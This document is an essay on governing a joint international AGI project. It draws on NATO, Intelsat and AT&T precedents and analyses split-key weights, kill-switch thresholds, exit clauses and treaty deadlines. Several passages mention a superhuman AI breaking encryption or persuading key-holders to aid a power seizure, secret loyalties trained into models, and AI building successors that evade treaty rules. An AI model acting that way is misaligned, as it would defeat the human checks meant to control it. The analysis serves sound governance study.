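In 1993 NATO wanted the planes to help enforce a ban on flights over Bosnia, but one of Germany's governing parties went to court over whether German soldiers could take part. NATO's secretary-general told the court that the Germans were "decisive" and that things would go badly without them, according to The Independent. The court let them fly, but by then the dispute had come close to disrupting the first combat mission in NATO's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court OKs German Crews for NATO Missions* (1993).

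Ten years later the planes watched over Turkey during the invasion of neighbouring Iraq. They took orders from NATO's supreme commander in Europe, but the German government said several times that it would withdraw its soldiers if Turkey joined the war. There were Germans on board all 105 flights, and the government had not asked the German parliament to approve them. Five years after the last flight, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) held that it should have done so.

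When NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, Germany took 60 to 70 soldiers off AWACS flights over the Mediterranean and four ships out of NATO's command, according to SAnews' *Germany withdraws from NATO operations* (2011). But the AWACS planes went on directing all of NATO's aircraft over Libya until the end of October, according to NATO's *Last Air Mission of Unified Protector concluded* (2011). Germany also left the planes' home base open.

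Germany had also helped NATO replace the missing crews. Two days after news of the withdrawal, its parliament voted to send up to 300 soldiers for AWACS flights over Afghanistan, which freed other crews for Libya, according to Stars and Stripes' *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya* (2011). National limits that no NATO commander could raise applied there as well. The German parliament had capped the country's force in Afghanistan at 5,350 soldiers, and the crews had to fit under that cap (Westerwelle, *Speech by Foreign Minister Guido Westerwelle to the German Bundestag*, 2011).

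Even Germany's refusal to join the Libya intervention was incomplete. In August 2011 the defence ministry admitted that 11 German soldiers had helped to choose bombing targets at a NATO headquarters in Italy. The government had told neither parliament nor the public, according to the Centre for Eastern Studies' *The dispute over the Bundeswehr's participation in the NATO-led intervention in Libya* (2011). A member of a joint AGI project could similarly oppose an operation in public while its engineers quietly worked on it.

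A refusal stops an operation only if nobody can replace the person or country that refuses. On 1 March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops use its territory. This prevented a ground offensive from Turkey into northern Iraq, but the invasion began from elsewhere less than three weeks later. Foreign engineers in an AGI project might be hard to replace at first. Once AI could do their work, a president could go ahead with a seizure of power even if all of them refused to help.

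### Six keys out of nine

The members of a joint project could still refuse to supply something that AI can't replace. In Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan, each of the nine founders holds part of the encrypted model weights, and six must agree to unlock them. Every founder's leadership can also use a kill switch that shuts down the data centres. The plan includes both measures to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once the project has built AGI.

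Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a secret in this way. To let any two members recover a secret number, a computer draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each member one point on the line. One member alone learns nothing about the number, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere, but any two members can use their points to find the line. To require six members out of nine, the computer uses a curve that takes six points to determine (a polynomial of degree five). Five members who pool their points still learn nothing about the secret. A project could encrypt the weights with one key and split that key among the founders.

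Suppose each founder has a 20 per cent chance of being corrupt, meaning that its key-holder would help with a seizure. The figure is only illustrative. If the founders are independent of each other, the chance that at least six of the nine are corrupt is

Σ (from *k* = 6 to 9) C(9, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.003,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* founders out of nine. That is about 0.3 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if one government held the whole key.

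The protection is much weaker if some founders always act together. If five of them move as a bloc that has a 20 per cent chance of being corrupt, the plotters need the bloc and only one of the other four. The chance of that is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8⁴), or about 12 per cent, nearly forty times as high as when all the founders act independently. The Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence, are an obvious candidate for such a bloc.

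Kill switches involve the same trade-off, because letting fewer founders halt the project makes blackmail easier, while requiring more of them to agree weakens the check on abuse. If each founder has a 20 per cent chance of being corrupt and any one of them can halt the project, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one corrupt founder can halt it. The table shows both risks for different thresholds under the same assumption.

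| Founders needed to halt the project | Enough corrupt founders to halt it (%) | Too few honest founders to halt it (%) | Too few honest founders, if five act as a bloc (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 0.00005 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 56 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.03 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.3 | 12 |

A founder who halts the project for a bad reason does not gain the use of the AI, and the others can usually restart it, whereas a successful seizure may be permanent. This favours requiring only a few founders to agree to a halt, and two or three seems a reasonable choice with these numbers. A threshold of one would let any single government halt the project over a passing dispute.

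The design of the shutdown switch matters as much as the number of founders needed to use it. If the computers stop only on command, a host government can keep them running by cutting the cable that carries the command, but cutting it would stop computers that need continual permission to run. If seven of the nine founders had to renew that permission every day, any three could halt the project by not renewing it.

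Split keys protect stored weights, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so switches must protect them while they are in use. Some chips keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, which makes the weights harder to steal from a running machine. But a government that controls the building can take the machine apart, and its engineers may find a way to read the weights.

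### What soldiers could take

A host government's police or army could enter a data centre whatever the treaty said. After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkish authorities cut off outside power to Incirlik air base for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander. By most estimates, the United States kept about 50 nuclear bombs there. The bombs had coded locks, so anyone who seized one could not simply set it off, but the Americans still depended on the host country for electricity and access.

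Under the Intelsat for AGI plan, American soldiers could seize half of the project's computers. Most of the contractor's engineers would probably be in the United States too. If the switches worked before anyone could copy the running model, the soldiers would get computers without usable weights. The president could order the engineers to train a new model, but a run that had taken three months on all of the project's computers would take about six months on half of them.

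Meanwhile, the other eight founders would still hold their parts of the key, and any six could unlock the weights without American consent. If they had kept an encrypted copy abroad, they could run the AI on the other half of the computers while the Americans were still training a replacement. That would give a president a strong reason not to attempt a seizure. This deterrent would be strongest if the other founders had enough engineers of their own to run the AI.

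A president could prepare for this by having American engineers hide a copy of the decrypted weights months before the seizure, or leave a flaw in the switch that only they knew about. The government could also detain any foreign key-holders who were in the country. Founders could reduce these risks by keeping their keys at home, testing the switches without notice and posting their own technicians at every site. This would take perhaps a few dozen people. Better AI need not replace them, because their governments would be paying them to be independent of the project's AI, not to work faster than it.

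Moving more of the computers out of the United States would also help. If each of the nine founding countries hosted an equal share, no army could seize more than about 11 per cent of them by occupying the sites in its own country. But Forethought proposes that the United States host half, because it doubts that the Americans would join for much less and because electricity is cheaper there than in most of the other founding countries.

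Locks and switches would be least reliable against a president who could already use a superhuman AI. The AI might find a flaw in the encryption software or write messages that persuaded a key-holder in Wellington to cooperate. The founders would then depend on the AI refusing to help, so they would need to test whether it would refuse before they allowed it to run.

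## Which arrangement could be undone?

Any of the four arrangements could have flaws nobody foresaw, so it matters whether anyone could correct them later. The keys and kill switches in Forethought's plan let members of a joint project stop it for a while. Ending the project for good, or taking it away from the people who run it, is harder.

An arrangement is reversible to the extent that people outside the group it empowers can later change or end it. A board's power to dissolve its project does not make the project reversible if nobody else can force the board to use that power. One can judge reversibility by asking who would have to agree to a change, what they would have to give up, and whether others could force them to agree.

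| Change | Who would have to agree | What the people in charge would give up | Could others force them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up a winning company | A court or Congress | Control of the strongest AI | Yes, while the government doesn't depend on that AI |
| Voting out a government with a national project | Voters | Command of the AI and the army | Yes, while soldiers and officials obey the law |
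| Dissolving a joint project | Members with two-thirds of the votes, including the United States | A monopoly and its income | Not by voting, only by stopping the computers |
| Merging competing projects | Their owners or their government | Their independence | Yes, until one of them is too far ahead |

### A new president inherits the project

An election can remove a president who misuses a national project, if the loser leaves office. But the winner takes over the same AI and staff, along with any secret loyalty that engineers have trained into the model. The election changes who holds the power without reducing it, and few new presidents would want to give it up.

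Congress could end a national project more easily if the president had only directed the AI companies through the Defense Production Act, without merging or nationalising them. The companies would keep their owners, offices and engineers, and could compete again once the government released them. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so Congress could remove the project's legal basis by letting them lapse.

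*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that the project's leaders keep the option of abandoning the rush to AGI. Work would have to stop at set levels of risk, technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and each new stage would need a positive argument that it was safe. These rules are meant more to prevent accidents than to limit power, but a pause would also give Congress time to act before the AI improves again.

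### How the United States broke up AT&T

The best-known American example of undoing a private monopoly is the breakup of AT&T, which had about a million employees, ran most of the country's telephone service and made most of its equipment. The Justice Department sued it under competition law in November 1974, and the two sides settled in January 1982. Two years later AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms.

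The break-up of AT&T was possible partly because the government could act without the company's help. The armed forces relied on the telephone network, and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted the Justice Department to drop the case. The department went ahead anyway, and AT&T could not use its network to stop a judge from ruling. AT&T also benefited from the settlement, which freed it from a 1956 agreement that had kept it out of the computer business. The local companies already had their own exchanges, staff and customers, so the split followed existing boundaries.

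A winning AI company would be harder to break up than AT&T on all three counts. The government might depend on its AI for defence, the company might want nothing the government could offer, and a single model has no regional branches to split off. The AT&T case also took just over nine years. If AI made research ten times as fast, a case that long would span more than 90 years of progress at the ordinary pace. A law limiting the leader's advantage in advance would be much more useful than a lawsuit afterwards.

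The regional telephone companies recombined much more easily. One of them, SBC, bought two of the others in the 1990s, AT&T itself in 2005 and BellSouth in 2006. That put four of the original seven under one owner, which took AT&T's name. Regulators had to approve these deals, but nobody had to force the companies to make them, because both buyers and sellers expected to gain.

### Merging later or splitting later

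Several AI projects can merge later, but a single project is hard to split, which is an argument for starting with several. AT&T's history supports this argument, though some differences between AI and telephones strengthen it and others weaken it.

Splitting an AI project could be technically easy. Each successor would get a copy of the model weights and a share of the chips. If AI had already replaced most of the staff, each would get a copy of the workforce too. Splitting the project into five equal successors would lower the index of computing shares from 1 to 0.20 in a day. Any secret loyalty in the original model would be in all five copies, so the successors would not be independent at first. But the main obstacle is forcing the project's leaders to hand over the copies, because a project with no rivals may be strong enough to refuse.

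How a government creates a single project also affects how easily it can split that project later. Forethought counts both merging all the existing projects and closing all but the leader as centralising. Closures would be harder to undo, because the closed projects' engineers would scatter and their models would fall behind. A merged project could keep the old companies as separate divisions with their own models, though this would make it somewhat less efficient.

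Competing projects can also do things that a later merger can't reverse. If one of them publishes its weights or lets a thief copy them, merging the projects won't bring the copies back. Keeping several projects therefore leaves more room to decide later whether to concentrate power than to decide later who has dangerous AI.

A race can also become impossible to undo. If one project gains a decisive lead, its rivals and its government may no longer be able to bring it into a merger. Waiting to see how the race goes is reasonable only if that risk is fairly small.

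An invented example shows how small the chance of a runaway winner must be for waiting to be the better choice. Suppose a government thinks one project and several are equally likely to be the better arrangement. If it merges the projects now and can undo a mistaken merger one time in five, it ends up with the better arrangement 60 per cent of the time. If it waits until the answer is clear, it always gets the better arrangement unless a runaway winner emerges first. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of a runaway winner is below 40 per cent. If the leader's resistance meant that a late merger would work only 70 per cent of the time, that limit would fall to about 29 per cent.

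The calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. Someone who thinks a runaway winner would be much worse than an unnecessary merger, or who expects a late merger to be hasty and badly designed, should accept less risk before merging. Some supporters of a single project argue that one is coming anyway, so governments should set up a good version early. Forethought agrees that governments should do this if a single project is inevitable, but it doesn't think one is, partly because American law already puts pressure on monopolies.

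### What a departing member could take

Members can leave a joint project, which gives it a way of being undone that the other arrangements lack. Intelsat made leaving fairly easy. Under its permanent agreement, a departing country lost its vote as soon as it gave notice, and Intelsat later paid it the value of its investment, less what it owed. The country could use that money to buy satellites or telephone cables from another supplier. Money would be much less useful to a country leaving an AGI project that had no rivals, because nobody else would have comparable AI to sell.

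Under Forethought's draft treaty, a founder that left the project would not get the model weights, because the project owns the models. The founder would still hold its piece of the key, but unlocking the weights takes six of the nine pieces.

A state that left the joint project might keep the data centres on its own territory. The draft specifies where the computers would be but not who would own them, and the host could use its police to seize them. Some of the state's citizens would come home with valuable knowledge, though the contractor would probably keep most of the engineers.

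How quickly a country could start again depends mostly on its share of the computers. The table assumes that the eight smaller founders host equal shares of the half of the project's computers outside the United States, that countries keep whatever is on their territory, and that the last training run used all the project's computers for three months.

| Who leaves | Share of the computers (%) | Time to repeat the run alone | Could they unlock the stored weights? |
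|---|---|---|---|
| One smaller founder | 6.25 | 4 years | No |
| Four smaller founders together | 25 | 1 year | No |
| All eight smaller founders | 50 | 6 months | Yes |
| The United States | 50 | 6 months | No |

If four founders left together, the remaining five couldn't unlock the stored weights either, because they would have one too few pieces of the key. The project could avoid this by dividing the key again before the four left, but it would need at least one of them to help. Copies of the model already running would be unaffected. Four founders could therefore pressure the others by leaving together, though less reliably than with a kill switch.

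After four years, a smaller founder that left alone would have only a copy of a model that the project had long since replaced, and the remaining members would have stopped selling it advanced chips. The United States, by contrast, could start again in six months with most of the engineers. A treaty that gave every member the same right to leave would therefore strengthen the most powerful member, because only its threat to leave would worry the others much.

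In a newsletter footnote, Forethought admits that the United States might reject switches that let other founders shut down its data centres. It suggests that each founder could instead own a fixed share of the chips and destroy that share if others broke the agreement. It would then be clear who owned which chips when a member left. But the threat is weak, because a founder that destroyed 6.25 per cent of the chips would lengthen a three-month training run by only about six days. Even if all eight smaller founders destroyed theirs, the United States would still have half of the original chips.

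### Easy exit and a new race

The right to leave protects members only if they can take something useful with them. But a member that leaves with chips, engineers and perhaps a copy of the weights can train its own frontier models, which gives the others a reason to speed up or leave too. If each of nine members has a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaves within five years is 90 per cent. Most departures wouldn't matter much, because a member like New Zealand could not start a race. If only two members could start one, the chance that at least one of them leaves in that time is 40 per cent.

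States have left arms treaties and then built the weapons those treaties restricted. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of the main navies, and any party could end it for everyone on two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the big naval powers were soon building battleships again. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, using plutonium from a reactor it had started running while a member. A member of a joint AGI project could similarly learn from the project's engineers for years before leaving.

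Finke proposes terms for ending an agreement that limits the computing power used to train AI. A joint project would need the same kind of limit to stop development elsewhere. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started one. That is shorter than about 70 per cent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. But if AI made research ten times as fast, four months would bring more than three years of ordinary progress, and a departing member could use the notice period to prepare its own training run.

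Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. That makes sense for preventing a race, but much less for preventing an abuse of power, because members would most need to be able to leave the project if it had no outside rivals.

One compromise would let a country leave the board and take its money and chips to use for smaller models, while the limit on its frontier training stayed in force for some years. Departures would then be less likely to restart the race, but the threat of leaving would also put less pressure on a project that was misusing its AI. If the main worry is abuse, a shared power to shut down the project's computers protects members better than a right to leave, because using that power doesn't give anyone a rival AI.

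### Who decides when the limits end?

A ban on outside development may also outlast its purpose. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set conditions for ending the treaty altogether. Their exit clauses mainly cover countries that want to leave early.

Finke's proposed agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which it would be safe to relax the limit. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

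A fixed date for ending the limit is easy to check, but AI may not be safe by then. A safety test is more relevant, though it is easier to dispute whether it has been met. Members might require, for example, that well-paid testers fail to get anything dangerous out of a capable model, or that researchers can explain its outputs completely. They could also wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but anyone who wanted to keep the limit could then cause an incident.

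A joint project would have more to gain than any other organisation from keeping the limit on outsiders' computing. Forethought's draft nevertheless lets the project adjust the computing threshold above which outsiders need its permission. Adjusting it isn't on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could do it alone. Giving the decision to a separate body, as Finke proposes, would make the monopoly easier to end.

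### Five years after AGI, or one month before

Forethought's draft treaty is meant to be temporary. Its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when the project had reached AGI. The treaty is temporary because Forethought thinks that designing a good world government is very difficult, and that people will do it better after more thought and with AGI to help them.

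At the deadline, the weaker members would be asking for more control just when the project needed them least. If AGI arrived in 2030 and made research ten times as fast, the project could have made 50 years' worth of ordinary progress by 2035. Intelsat's interim agreement was easier to replace, because Europe was catching up in satellites when the United States accepted a smaller share of the votes. The interim agreement still lasted eight and a half years, according to the dates in SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*, an archival record.

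The draft treaty also doesn't provide for a missed deadline. If the interim terms continued, the United States would keep its majority by refusing every alternative.

Another of Forethought's proposals would hold the negotiations much earlier. The United States would promise to pause frontier development for one month once AI crossed a set threshold, and would call an international convention. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when AI had crossed the threshold. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates to draft treaties on questions such as further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and how to protect democracy once armies no longer need human soldiers.

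The timing is the best part of this plan. Governments would meet when an intelligence explosion looked close enough to take seriously, but before any country was so far ahead that it could ignore the others' threats. The leader would also lose little by pausing for a month if its lead was longer than that. But a month is very short. The conference that finished the United Nations Charter in 1945 took two months, even though it started from a draft that the great powers had prepared the year before. The plan would work better if governments wrote most of the treaties in advance and left only the disputed points for the convention.

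The United States might also break its promise to pause. Researchers could pledge to stop work if it did, and that threat would be serious as long as the companies still needed them. Forethought itself says it is unclear whether enforcement would work. Once someone had superhuman AI, the convention's treaties would face the same problem as the five-year deadline.

### Why keep the promise?

Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to destroy them. One difficulty is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a government that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Another is that intentions change, because new leaders take over or because power changes the old ones. Both difficulties also apply to a joint project's deadline. Even if the officials who signed the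 treaty intended to honor it, their successors might ignore it.

A government can't prove its good faith by making a large sacrifice now, because one that planned to break its promise would gladly do the same, having even more to gain from being trusted. Damage to its reputation might not deter it either if it no longer needed other countries. Patell and Guest have more hope for deposits that a government forfeits if it breaks its word. For a joint project, the United States might put a trillion dollars of assets under other members' control until the new treaty took effect. But the deposit would have to be worth more to the United States than permanent control of the AI, and it is hard to think of any asset that would be.

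A stronger approach would make the promise impossible to break. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes a proposal by Maas and Olasunkanmi for "treaty-following AI", which would generally obey its users but refuse to do anything that violated a particular treaty. Before acting, it would reason about whether the action was legal. A joint project's AI could then refuse the old board's orders once the deadline had passed. *Mind The Gap* questions whether an AI can really reflect on the law and reach a decision this way.

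Patell and Guest also point out that developers can't yet make AI refuse requests reliably, and that anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain a model to drop its refusals. They add that the AI might help build a successor that didn't follow the treaty, unless every generation passed the rule on. Other countries would also need to know that there was no second, secret AI without the rule.

If developers solved these problems, they could make an AI's behaviour permanent, and whoever controlled the training could use the same method to lock in something much worse than a deadline. Members would have to be very sure of the treaty's wording before building it into an AI that nobody could correct.

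Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme cases. If other countries aren't sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage or would abuse it, weaker guarantees may be enough to prevent a war. The guarantees might also need to last only until those countries caught up. This last point helps less with a joint project's deadline, because a ban on outside training is meant to prevent anyone from catching up.

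The members could improve their chances by changing what happens if they do nothing. Suppose the computers need regular permission from seven of the nine founders to keep running, and the treaty obliges the founders to give it only until the deadline. Any three founders could then stop the AI until there was a new agreement. The United States would have a reason to negotiate, because delay would no longer preserve its majority. Three founders could also hold out for unreasonable terms, but the stoppage would hurt them too if their own economies ran on the project's AI. The switches that enforce this must still work after five years of superhuman AI, so the founders would need to keep testing them and be ready to stop the project early if one failed.
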